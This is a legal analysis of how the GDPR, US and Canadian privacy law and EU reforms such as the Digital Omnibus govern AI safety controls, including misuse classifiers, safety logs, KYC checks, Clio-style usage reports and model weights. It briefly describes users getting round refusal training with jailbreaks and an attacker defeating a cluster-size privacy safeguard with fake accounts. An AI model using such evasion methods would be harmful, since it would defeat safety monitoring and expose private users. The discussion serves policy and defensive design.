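# How data protection law affects technical AI safety controls

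## The safety controls and the laws that bear on them

Data protection law governs when organisations may collect information about people, what they may use it for, how long they may keep it and whom they may give it to. Technical AI safety controls are measures that an AI model's provider or a government puts around the model to stop people from using it to cause serious harm. Data protection law affects most of these controls because they either use information about users or restrict who can see it. For example, a provider has to look at what people type to catch someone preparing a cyberattack, and it has to know who its customers are to keep a banned customer out.

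The central statute is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and reaches many providers outside Europe.

### Four controls

The most familiar control is usage logging. The provider stores prompts, outputs and account details, and runs a misuse classifier, a model that scores conversations for signs of prohibited or dangerous use. A high score can trigger a refusal, send the conversation to a human reviewer or lead to a ban. The stored record, or safety log, helps the provider stop people who use the model for fraud, malware or weapons work. It also lets engineers reconstruct what happened when the model itself misbehaves. A large part of the case for keeping a log is that some harmful projects look innocent when each prompt is read alone.

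Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where anti-money-laundering rules require banks to verify their clients' identities. An AI or computing provider might likewise ask for a passport or company registration before selling access to a powerful model. The aim is to prevent anonymous access, including by people the provider has already banned. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models in use, Ansari (2026) points out that proposals for such checks were developed around model training, where a provider deals with a few large customers who commit to long computing jobs. A provider that answers prompts receives a very large number of small requests, many of them sent by software, and nobody has worked out in practical detail how the checks would apply to these requests.

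Encrypted inference means running a model so that the provider cannot read the user's input or the output. One method decrypts the prompt only inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Another, homomorphic encryption, computes directly on the encrypted data and is far slower. Both methods are meant to keep confidential material from the provider's staff, hackers and anyone who might compel the provider to hand it over. Encryption also prevents a misuse classifier from reading the material, unless the classifier runs inside the protected area too.

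Under shared model governance, no single party can run, change or release a model alone. For example, five partners might each hold a share of the key that unlocks the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), with any three shares needed to load it. This prevents a thief, a rogue employee or a single government from taking over the model. Shared governance seems to involve personal data less than the other controls do, but that changes if the partners share logs or if someone shows that the weights themselves contain information about people.

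### The GDPR's working parts

Personal data are any information relating to a person who is identified or can be identified, and online identifiers such as IP addresses can be enough. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that people are reasonably likely to use to identify them. "Processing" covers almost anything one can do with such data, and *GDPR recitals and articles* (2017) lists operations from collection and consultation to disclosure and erasure. A classifier that scores a prompt therefore processes any personal data in it, even if it stores nothing. The law protects people, not companies, so in a KYC check it covers a director's passport but not the corporate customer's name and contact details. Data on health, beliefs, ethnicity and similar matters, and biometric data used to identify someone, are special categories that need an extra justification.

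The controller decides why and how data are used and carries most of the duties, while a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. One company can hold both roles over the same prompt. It acts as a processor when it answers a business customer's question, and very likely as a controller once it decides, for its own reasons, to search that question for misuse. The GDPR exempts a private person chatting at home but still applies to the chatbot's provider.

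Every use of personal data needs at least one of the six lawful bases in Article 6:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person that makes the use necessary
- a legal obligation on the controller
- the vital interests of some person
- a task in the public interest or an exercise of official authority
- the legitimate interests of the controller or someone else, unless the person's own interests and rights outweigh them

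Consent is a poor basis for misuse monitoring because people may withdraw it at any time, and the users a provider most wants to monitor would be the first to do so. The legal-obligation basis requires an obligation under EU or member state law, so a US statute ordering a company to keep logs would not qualify. Providers therefore have to rely on legitimate interests for much of this monitoring. The recitals name fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, but they do not mention the misuse of AI models, which EU legislators did not have in mind in 2016.

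The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* lists seven principles from Article 5 that a provider must follow in addition to having a lawful basis. Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent, so a provider has to tell users why it uses their data, how long it keeps the data, who receives them and whether they leave the EU. Purpose limitation allows the provider to use data only for the purposes it has named and for compatible ones. In the Commission's example, a bank may reuse a client's data to check whether the client qualifies for a better loan, but needs explicit consent to share the data with insurance firms. Data minimisation lets a provider collect only the data its purpose requires, and storage limitation lets it keep them only as long as that purpose requires. Data must also be accurate and secure, and under the accountability principle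 the controller must be able to prove that it complies. Minimisation and storage limitation are difficult to apply to safety logs, because a provider cannot know in advance which of many unremarkable prompts will later matter.

People have the right to get a copy of their data from the controller, to have errors corrected, and in some circumstances to have the data erased or object to their use. They can also complain to a data protection authority, the independent public body that enforces the law in each country. The European Commission's *What if my company/organisation fails to comply with the data protection rules?* explains that these authorities can warn a company, reprimand it, and order it to stop processing temporarily or permanently. They can also fine it up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *What are the sanctions if my organisation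 does not comply*, guidance from the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit. For a large AI company, an order to stop processing may well be a greater threat than a fine, because it can force the company to switch off a safety control.

EU legislators are revising the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package known as the Digital Omnibus, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data, among other changes. Member state governments settled their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Their version would also permit some use of sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems, with added safeguards (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but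 raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Negotiations were to begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The present GDPR stands until the institutions adopt a final text.

### The United States, Canada and two kinds of "export law"

The United States has no general data protection statute like the GDPR. In the EU a company needs a lawful basis before it processes personal data, whereas much of American law allows processing unless a specific rule forbids it. Federal laws cover particular sectors. HIPAA applies to health records held by hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act applies to financial institutions. The Federal Trade Commission also polices unfair and deceptive conduct, including companies breaking their own privacy promises, and California and a growing number of other states have passed broader privacy laws. A safety log that holds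 a clinic's prompts can therefore be regulated much more strictly than one that holds a hobbyist's.

Under PIPEDA, Canada's federal private-sector privacy statute, an organisation needs a person's knowledge and consent to handle their personal information unless a listed exception applies. Even with consent, it may pursue only purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. PIPEDA has no open-ended counterpart to legitimate interests, so a provider that monitors for misuse must either find an exception or get users' consent to the monitoring.

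"Export law" can mean either data transfer rules or export controls, which are unrelated. Data transfer rules limit sending personal data to another country, or giving access to them from there, so that people stay protected once their data have left. Export controls limit the supply of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons, mostly for reasons of national security. A company that lets reviewers in Manila read a French user's conversations must justify the data transfer, and it may need an export licence if it lets an engineer there download the model's weights. The two can also conflict, because a company that has to keep its technology from certain foreigners needs to find out who and where its users are, and so collects more personal data.

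### One prompt from Lyon

Suppose a microbiologist at a hospital in Lyon wants to know why an infection has stopped responding to antibiotics. The microbiologist pastes notes on three patients into a model run by a US company and asks which mutations might explain the resistance. The notes include the patients' ages, wards and admission dates, but not their names.

The GDPR binds the hospital when the data is collected because the hospital is in the EU. It very probably binds the American company too, since Article 3 covers firms outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. The prompt carries data about the researcher, through the account and IP address, and about three patients who have never heard of the company. Ages, wards and dates may be enough to identify a patient. If so, the hospital is handling health data and needs one of the justifications in Article 9 as well as a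 lawful basis. The hospital should also have read the contract. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter of a training course for data protection professionals, advises customers to check what the provider retains and can access, because the provider usually controls those settings.

The transfer rules apply as soon as the hospital sends patients' data to the United States, before the model produces any output.

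The misuse classifier then scores the prompt, and may well classify a question about resistant bacteria as weapons research. This scoring is processing for the company's own purpose, so the company needs its own lawful basis and cannot simply rely on the hospital's. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's reliability or behaviour, so a risk score attached to the researcher's account plausibly counts as profiling. If the software closes the account based on that score alone, the rules on automated decisions may also apply.

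When the company stores the flagged conversation, the storage limitation principle requires it to set an end date for keeping the record, or at least a date for review, and to have a reason for the date it chooses. The company must also secure the record, and the researcher can ask for a copy.

An employee then reads the conversation to check whether the alarm is real. This is also processing, and the Commission's guidance on default settings would restrict access to a limited number of people who need to know. If the employee works in a third country, that access is a further transfer.

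The last control is disclosure. A worried reviewer might want to alert the police. Recital 50 treats reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to a competent authority as a legitimate interest, unless a binding duty of secrecy forbids it, and medical confidentiality is probably such a duty. The recital does not cover a warning to another AI company, which would need a separate justification. LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that AI providers already have lawful ways to share critical threat information with authorities but no clear duty to do so. It argues for a central reporting system because a banned user can move to another model. In this case, the user is a microbiologist doing routine work, so a report would have exposed three patients without any safety benefit.

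### Four grades of feasibility

Ansari rates each control by technical readiness, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and finds commercial technology already in production for fifteen of the twenty. Those ratings assume a cooperative company and users of modest skill. Legal feasibility needs a separate scale, because a company can own a working tool that it may not switch on. Four grades cover the ground:

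- *Forbidden*: no version of the control that would still do its job is lawful. Keeping every user's prompts under their names for ever, in case they prove useful, belongs here.
- *Allowed on conditions*: the provider can meet the law's demands with ordinary effort and without weakening the control much. Scoring prompts for misuse, with clear notice to users and a written assessment of their interests, is a plausible candidate.
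- *Allowed but costly*: a lawful version exists, but it takes so much money, time or effectiveness that a sensible provider might cut it back or drop it. A hospital that will only use a model on its own machines puts its supplier in this position.
- *Required*: the law obliges someone to do it. Appropriate security for stored logs is the plainest case.

Each grade applies to a specific version of a control, used for a specific purpose in a specific place. This report grades a passport check on every free user in France, for example, rather than "KYC" in general. Where to draw the line between conditions and costs is a judgement that depends partly on the company's size. A legal assessment that would be a minor task for a large laboratory could end a start-up's project.

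### Obstacle or discipline

People who work on AI safety often find privacy law an obstacle. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that KYC for cloud providers has been "deemed incompatible" with privacy regimes, but that judgment comes from a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, not a court. Ansari argues more generally that checking each query intrudes on users in a way that checking a training run does not, and that the law for such monitoring lags behind the technology.

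The search for child abuse material offers a loose precedent. Communication services in the EU have needed an exemption from privacy rules to look for it voluntarily, and in July 2026 the European Parliament backed a more limited version of that exemption (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026). Those services carry messages between people, which a chatbot mostly does not. But if detection with so clear a purpose needed an exemption, AI companies have some reason to worry about their own detection. One of Anthropic's lawyers described the tension between product safety and user privacy as among the "hardest questions" the company faces daily (Whitford, *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety*, 2026).

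The opposing view is that privacy law is already a kind of safety law. *Generative AI and data protection* even calls data protection authorities AI regulators. *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the same training course, bases safety duties on Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to take measures against the risks their processing poses to people's rights and freedoms. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a later chapter, adds that the duty continues after release and recommends logging to discover harm. On that reading, the GDPR gives a company reason to keep logs as well as to limit them.

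The supportive reading is limited, however, because Article 25 concerns risks that arise from the processing of personal data. It fits the harm done when a medical model misdiagnoses a patient much better than the harm done when a user gets help with a pathogen, whose victims may be people whose data nobody processed. For harms like the second, privacy law mainly governs how a provider may monitor users and seldom requires it to. Even so, the obstacle to monitoring can be smaller than it looks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* itself sketches a form of monitoring that would keep and inspect specific logs only when a high-precision filter indicates particular kinds of misuse, which is close to what data minimisation would demand anyway. How much safety this design gives up depends on how often the filter misses misuse, and on how many dangerous projects become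 apparent only across weeks of conversations that it did not flag.

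## Personal data: which safety records and models the law covers

The GDPR applies to a safety record only if the record contains personal data. If a provider could remove from its logs everything that points to a person, it would need no lawful basis to keep them and could keep them indefinitely. Removing all of this information is difficult, and it would defeat the purpose of some controls. For example, a provider must be able to distinguish a user from others to ban them.

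### Anonymous and pseudonymised data

Under Article 4(1), information is personal data if it relates to a person who can be identified. An unusual combination of facts can be enough to identify someone without a name. Under Recital 26, the test covers any means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including singling someone out of a group. Relevant factors include the cost of identification, the time it takes and the available technology.

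Data are anonymous if nobody could identify a person from them by any means reasonably likely to be used, and the GDPR does not apply to them. Pseudonymised data can still be linked to a person, but only with extra information that the controller keeps separately. For example, a provider pseudonymises its log if it replaces the account names with random numbers and locks the list that matches numbers to names in another system. Destroying the list would not necessarily make the log anonymous, because people often reveal who they are in what they write.

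The test for anonymity takes account of technology, so data can stop being anonymous even if nobody changes them. A language model can now search a million prompts for clues about who wrote them, which would once have taken many analysts. A provider that judged a log anonymous in 2022 should probably reassess it.

### EDPS v SRB

Lawyers long disagreed about whether pseudonymised data are personal for everyone or only for those who can access the key. The Court of Justice of the EU largely settled the question in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025).

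In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, wrote down the holdings of shareholders and some creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It later invited them to comment on whether they deserved compensation, once they had proved who they were. The SRB gave each comment a random code, and the staff who read the comments could not see the names. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which was valuing the investors' losses and never had access to the names. Five investors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees EU institutions, because the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

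One issue was whether the comments "related" to their authors. The General Court had wanted the EDPS to examine the content, purpose and effects of each comment. The Court of Justice thought this unnecessary for personal opinions. Its press summary, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), explains that opinions express a person's thinking and are therefore closely linked to that person.

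The Court of Justice of the EU rejected the EDPS's further argument that pseudonymised data are always personal because a key exists somewhere. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which held the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding while it had the comments and could not identify the authors in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. It added that if a company passes coded data to someone who can identify the people in them, the data are personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the company that passed them on.

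The SRB still lost on the point that had started the dispute. When a controller collects personal data, it has to tell people who will receive the data, so that they can decide whether to provide it. The Court therefore assessed whether people were identifiable at the time of collection and from the SRB's perspective. The SRB should have named Deloitte as a recipient, regardless of whether Deloitte could later identify anyone from the data.

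The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation identically. The ruling therefore matters to an AI provider that wants to send pseudonymised conversations to an outside safety researcher. Even if the GDPR does not apply to the researcher, it applies to the provider, which must tell its users about this kind of recipient before sharing the conversations.

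### Prompts, hashed identifiers and scores

A raw prompt that the provider stores with an account is personal data in nearly every case. If it expresses an opinion, it relates to its author without further inquiry. A request to convert miles into kilometres expresses no opinion, but it still records what a particular account holder did at a particular time. Prompts also describe other people, such as the three patients in the Lyon example. Redaction software can remove names and telephone numbers, but it is less effective on a description that fits only one person. An outside researcher who receives coded prompts has a weaker argument than Deloitte had that the data is not personal in the recipient's hands. Deloitte received short answers on a narrow subject, which the SRB had already filtered and sorted, whereas a single chatbot conversation may cover someone's job, health and family.

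A business that builds an app on a provider's model sends its users' prompts through an API, a connection between the two companies' software. It may attach a hashed identifier to each call so that the provider can notice when one user keeps asking about nerve agents. The app makes the identifier by running something like the user's email address through a hash function, which turns it into a fixed-length string. The same address always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly reverse the calculation. But anyone with a list of addresses can hash them and look for a match. A provider that also runs a consumer chatbot has a very long list, so a plain hash does little to hide users' identities from it. The app can prevent this matching by mixing a secret key into the calculation.

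The identifier is personal data for the app's operator, with or without a key, because the operator knows its users. Whether it is personal data for the provider depends on what else the provider can find out. The provider receives the identifier with the prompts, so it can link months of one person's prompts, any of which may contain a clue to who that person is. The contract may also entitle the provider to ask the operator who the user is. The Court of Justice of the EU recalled its 2016 finding in *Breyer* that information can be personal for a party that has legal means of getting the missing details from someone else. A better contract would let the provider demand that the operator block a user without learning the user's name. That would reduce safety only slightly and strengthen the argument that the identifier alone is not personal data for the provider. But the prompts could still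 identify the user, so most providers would be unwise to rely on that argument.

The argument is even weaker for lists of banned users that one developer shares with another. Such a list is useful only if the recipient can match the hashes against its own customers. If it can, the hashes are personal data for the recipient and indirectly for the sender.

A misuse score becomes personal data when the provider attaches it to an individual's account, because it is then an assessment of what that person was trying to do. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a script are the candidate's personal data. A classifier's score is similar because it concerns the user's conduct, the provider uses it to evaluate the user, and it can lead to a ban. A false alarm is also personal data, though inaccurate. A flag for suicide risk probably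 counts as health data, which would bring in the rules on special categories. If hundreds of staff use a company's account, the score may not relate to any identifiable individual. The storage limitation principle governs how long a provider may keep scores and hashes.

### Usage reports and Clio

A report that 3% of last month's conversations concerned malware identifies nobody, so the GDPR does not restrict keeping or publishing it. The provider still needs a lawful basis for processing the conversations used to produce the report. A more detailed report may identify someone, because a sufficiently specific category may contain only one person.

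Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to produce detailed reports without having staff read the conversations. It works as follows:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes down attributes such as its topic, leaving out private information. Software records simpler attributes, such as the number of turns.
2. The system converts each topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups nearby embeddings into clusters.
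3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model looks at samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again with instructions to omit private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes every cluster in which it finds private information.
6. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad headings down to thousands of narrow ones, which analysts can browse.

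In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Tamkin and colleagues also audited the privacy of a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no clusters with private information in the output. They defined private information more broadly than the GDPR does, to include details that would identify a 15-person business.

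These are a company's own results from 2024, and the privacy audit was small. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. If Clio used that minimum, 5,000 conversations could have produced at most 100 clusters. Even with no leaks found in 100 clusters, the true leak rate could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system that reports thousands of clusters could leak private information dozens of times.

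The minimum cluster size also protects people less than it seems to. An attacker could open enough accounts to fill a cluster with fake conversations resembling the target's, leaving the target's as the only real one. The system would count dozens of users and keep the cluster, and only the models' instructions to omit private details would still protect the target. *CanaryBench* (2026) stress-tests this kind of summary for leaks by planting invented secrets, called canaries, in the data and looking for them in the output.

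Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible reports,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the designer chooses. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, including someone's conversations can make any given report at most about 2.7 times as likely. A reader of the report therefore learns little about whether that person is in the data, and this remains true if an attacker supplied all the other conversations. Tamkin and colleagues thought the guarantee difficult to apply to Clio because the system produces rich text. *Urania* (2025) follows Clio's general design but generates its summaries, about 4,000 of them, with a differentially private method. It then groups them under about 70 themes. The grouping costs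 no further privacy, because it uses only summaries that already carry the guarantee.

The guarantee has a serious drawback for safety work. A procedure that hides any one person's contribution also tends to hide a group of five, even if those five are working on a pathogen, which is what a provider most wants to find. Clio's minimum cluster size has a similar effect, so aggregated reports are better at finding common misuse than rare misuse. Anthropic did use Clio to discover a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, and banned them.

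To ban those accounts, Anthropic had to trace a cluster back to its members. For staff who can do that, a cluster is pseudonymised data at best, and the GDPR still applies. A cluster's title may well be anonymous to someone who reads it in a published paper.

### Model weights

Model weights are the most disputed of these records. They are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well, and no particular number belongs to a particular person. But a model can memorise parts of its training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the model GPT-2 to reproduce passages that included people's names and contact details.

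Hamburg's data protection authority nevertheless argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. It said that training breaks text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and retains only statistical relations among them. In its view, these relations carry no information about an individual, and the attacks that recover training text can take disproportionate effort. The authority therefore reasoned that merely storing a model is not processing personal data, and that nobody can demand access to the weights or the deletion of anything in them. People can still exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The authority also concluded that unlawful training does not by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

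The European Data Protection Board took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The Board does not treat a model trained on personal data as automatically anonymous, and wants authorities to examine each model separately. A model is anonymous only if the risk of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from it, and the risk of someone obtaining such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer must be able to document how it selected and cleaned the training data and how well the model resisted known attacks. An internal model that only employees can use has fewer potential attackers than one whose weights anyone can download, so the developer of a downloadable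 model will probably need stronger evidence.

The Board's approach is more convincing. The test in Recital 26 depends on what people can find out, regardless of the form in which a file holds the information. An encrypted address book contains no readable names either, but it is plainly personal data for someone with the password. The Hamburg paper has a point about scale, since no known attack would recover anything about most people in a training set. But the Board's test already allows for that, because a developer who can demonstrate this has an anonymous model. The Board's opinion also carries more legal weight, because Article 65 of the GDPR lets the Board issue a binding decision if a national authority does not follow the opinion.

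The disagreement matters when someone asks a developer to delete their data. On the Hamburg view, the developer can comply by filtering the person's details out of the model's answers. On the Board's view, if the model is not anonymous, the right to erasure can extend to the weights. Retraining the model without the person's data would satisfy the request but could cost millions. "Unlearning" methods, which alter a finished model to suppress particular content, are cheaper but may leave traces of that content. A filter helps show that queries do not reveal personal data, but it does not stop someone who has the weights and can remove the filter.

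Regulators can go further than individuals. According to the Board's opinion, an authority might order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model, if that is proportionate. Such an order would have limited effect on a model with published weights, because the developer cannot recall other people's copies. Under the opinion, if a developer makes the model anonymous before deploying it, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, even if the training was unlawful.

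Safety teams face the same question about their own tools, because they may train misuse classifiers on flagged conversations. A classifier may still have memorised part of a conversation after the team deletes it from the log. A classifier that returns only a score reveals much less to an attacker than a model that writes text, so it has a good chance of passing the Board's test, but its developer would still have to run the attacks and keep the results. A partner that holds only a fragment of split weights may have an even stronger case, at least while the partners keep the fragments apart.

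### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, as first proposed, would have changed the definition of personal data. Millendorf reports in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* that the European Commission wanted to add three sentences to Article 4(1). In substance, information would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. It would also not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient might be able to do so.

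The Commission said it was taking account of the SRB ruling, according to the IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. Most of the proposal resembles the ruling, but the part about later recipients seems to go beyond it. The Court treats data as indirectly personal for a company that passes them to someone who can identify the people concerned. Under the Commission's text, the GDPR might not have applied to a provider that sent hashed identifiers to another developer, as long as the provider itself could not identify the users behind them, even if the other developer could. That would have made it easier for developers to warn each other about dangerous users, and also to pass data about innocent ones around the industry.

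The Board and the EDPS supported simplification in a joint opinion but firmly opposed the new definition, according to the GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*. White reports that the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

The member states had already dropped the new definition in a Council draft of 20 February 2026, which also removed a power for the Commission to adopt implementing rules on pseudonymisation. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the decision to drop the definition. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) was much less favourable, and counted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms as deleted by May. The Council's October position leaves the existing definition unchanged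 but adds wording on pseudonymisation.

The European Parliament is still working on its position on the bill, for which its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break your rights are not* reports that the committees' draft report still left out some issues over the summer because the political groups disagreed. In early December 2026, the Swedish business federation reported that the Parliament's negotiations had paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Digital Omnibus*). Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May on a separate bill on AI rules, which the Commission had proposed alongside this one, but that bill does not contain the GDPR changes. Even if the Parliament eventually backs the Commission's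 definition, it will have to persuade member states that have opposed that definition since February.

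## Lawful basis: when a provider may read conversations to prevent misuse

A provider that scores conversations for misuse is processing personal data in nearly every case, so it needs a lawful basis before its classifier reads the first prompt. An opponent of this monitoring could argue that no basis is available, and that the GDPR therefore forbids scanning everyone's conversations:

1. Scoring a conversation is processing of personal data and needs a lawful basis.
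2. No law obliges the provider to scan, and consent and the other bases do not fit, so the provider has to rely on legitimate interests.
3. Preventing crime is a job for the state, and a commercial company has no legitimate interest in it.
4. Scanning everyone is unnecessary, because almost nobody is planning anything dangerous.
5. The interests of millions of innocent users outweigh the provider's.
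6. Conversations are full of data about health and crime, which legitimate interests alone cannot justify processing.

The opponent is right about scoring, and nearly right that legitimate interests is the only possible lawful basis. Given those two points, the scanning would be unlawful if any one of the other four claims were correct. The claims about crime prevention, necessity and balance are probably wrong when a provider uses a well-designed classifier to look for grave harms. The claim about sensitive data is much harder to answer.

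### The AI Act and the duty to monitor

A legal obligation would be a more secure basis than legitimate interests, because it requires no balancing against users' interests and gives users no right to object. The obvious candidate is Article 55 of the EU AI Act. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could affect public health or security across the EU. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

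A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can comply. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), companies that sign it must monitor their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback and information about breaches. They must also adopt safety mitigations such as cleaning the training data and controlling access. The Code's own examples include "privacy-preserving" logging and filtering a model's inputs and outputs.

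This probably does not amount to a legal obligation to scan conversations. Under Article 6(3) of the GDPR, the law that imposes the obligation must determine the purpose of the processing, and regulators have long held that it must leave the controller little discretion over which data to process. Article 55 of the AI Act leaves the choice of mitigation to the provider, which might instead train the model to refuse or restrict who can use it. The Code's examples are only illustrative, and signing the Code is voluntary. A provider could reasonably argue that it has no choice in practice because its own tests show that no other mitigation is good enough, but a regulator would more likely treat this as evidence of a strong legitimate interest.

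The remaining lawful bases suit misuse monitoring less well. A contract justifies only processing that is indispensable to the service, and a chatbot can answer a question without scoring it for misuse. No law gives AI companies the public task of policing their users. The vital interests basis might cover a single emergency, but in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) the Court of Justice of the EU refused to let a social network use it for general, preventive collection.

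### Whose interest is it?

A provider can rely on legitimate interests only if it pursues a legitimate interest of its own or of a third party, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains this test in its *Guidelines 1/2024*, issued for consultation in October 2024. The provider must carry out the assessment and write it down before the processing starts.

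The interest must be lawful, precisely described and real when the data is processed. In one of the EDPB's examples, a neighbourhood watch wants to install cameras "for the greater good of society" and fails because it names no specific safety problem. An AI company that scanned conversations "to keep AI safe" would fail for the same reason. A much better description would be "detecting requests for help in making or spreading biological weapons".

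In a 2019 case about security cameras in a Romanian apartment building, the Court of Justice required a present interest but did not require that anyone had already been harmed. By similar reasoning, that interest is probably not speculative merely because the provider has never caught anyone making such a request.

*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* is the strongest authority against relying on crime prevention. The Court held that a commercial company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in collecting and sharing data to help the police prevent, detect and prosecute crime, because this is unrelated to its business. But a provider that blocks a request for help with a pathogen is controlling what its own product does, much as a chemical supplier screens its orders. It is also enforcing its terms of use and reducing its legal exposure, and Article 55 makes mitigating the risk of such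 misuse part of its business. The provider should therefore describe its purpose as preventing its model from giving dangerous help, because describing it as catching criminals would invite the objection that succeeded against Meta.

Oddly, the more people a misuse could harm, the less the potential victims' interests help the provider under this part of the test. The EDPB accepts the interests of "specific third parties" but mostly leaves those of the wider community to laws that impose duties or public tasks. A woman whose former partner uses a chatbot to stalk her is a specific third party, whereas the victims of an engineered pandemic could be anyone.

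Recitals 47 and 49, on fraud prevention and network security, help a provider that looks for stolen payment cards, hijacked accounts or attacks on its own systems, and perhaps one that looks for malware. They do not cover biological weapons, although the interests they name are only examples. The EDPB reads them strictly: a company must specify the kind of fraud it is trying to prevent, and that fraud must be of substantial importance. CIPL (2024), a privacy think tank with corporate members, objected that this reading is narrower than the recitals' text and leaves companies too little room to pre-empt new threats.

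### A classifier for biological weapons

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, and in ten of them users seek serious help with a biological weapon. Its classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent conversations. These figures are invented, but such requests are surely rare, and the comparison below depends mainly on their rarity.

| Practice | Innocent conversations staff read per day | Real cases staff see per day | Likely result of the test |
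|---|---|---|---|
| Software scores everyone and blocks high scores | 0 | 0 (software blocks 9) | Passes, with safeguards |
| Staff read everything flagged | about 10,000 | 9 | Doubtful if a second filter is available |
| Staff read what a second filter leaves | about 100 | 8 | Passes, with safeguards |
| Staff read 10,000 random conversations | about 10,000 | 0.01 | Fails without consent |

*Automated scoring of everyone.* Processing is unnecessary if the provider could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. Scoring a random tenth of conversations would be less intrusive, but it would catch only about one of the ten dangerous requests. Training the model to refuse is also less intrusive, but some users get around that training with specially designed prompts, called jailbreaks, which the classifier is partly there to catch. The opponent's point that dangerous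 users are rare therefore supports scanning everyone, since a provider that checks only a small sample of conversations will miss most of the dangerous ones.

The balance is closer. The EDPB counts the scale of the processing, the sensitivity of the data and any "chilling effect", and warns that continuous monitoring can make people feel that someone is always watching their private lives. A microbiologist, for example, might stop asking legitimate questions. The lives that a biological attack would threaten weigh on the other side. The extra intrusion is also small if the software discards low scores at once, because the provider's computers must process the prompt anyway to answer it, whereas a telephone company can connect calls without listening to them.

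Users' reasonable expectations count too. Neither a privacy notice nor the fact that every competitor scans conversations is enough by itself to establish that users expect scanning. A provider can strengthen its case with additional safeguards, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so good security does not count. The EDPB suggests letting people object unconditionally, but that would defeat the purpose of scanning for misuse. Publishing the classifier's false alarm rate and having outsiders audit it would be more suitable. A provider can also discuss the design with its regulator before launch, as companies do under the voluntary scheme described in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026).

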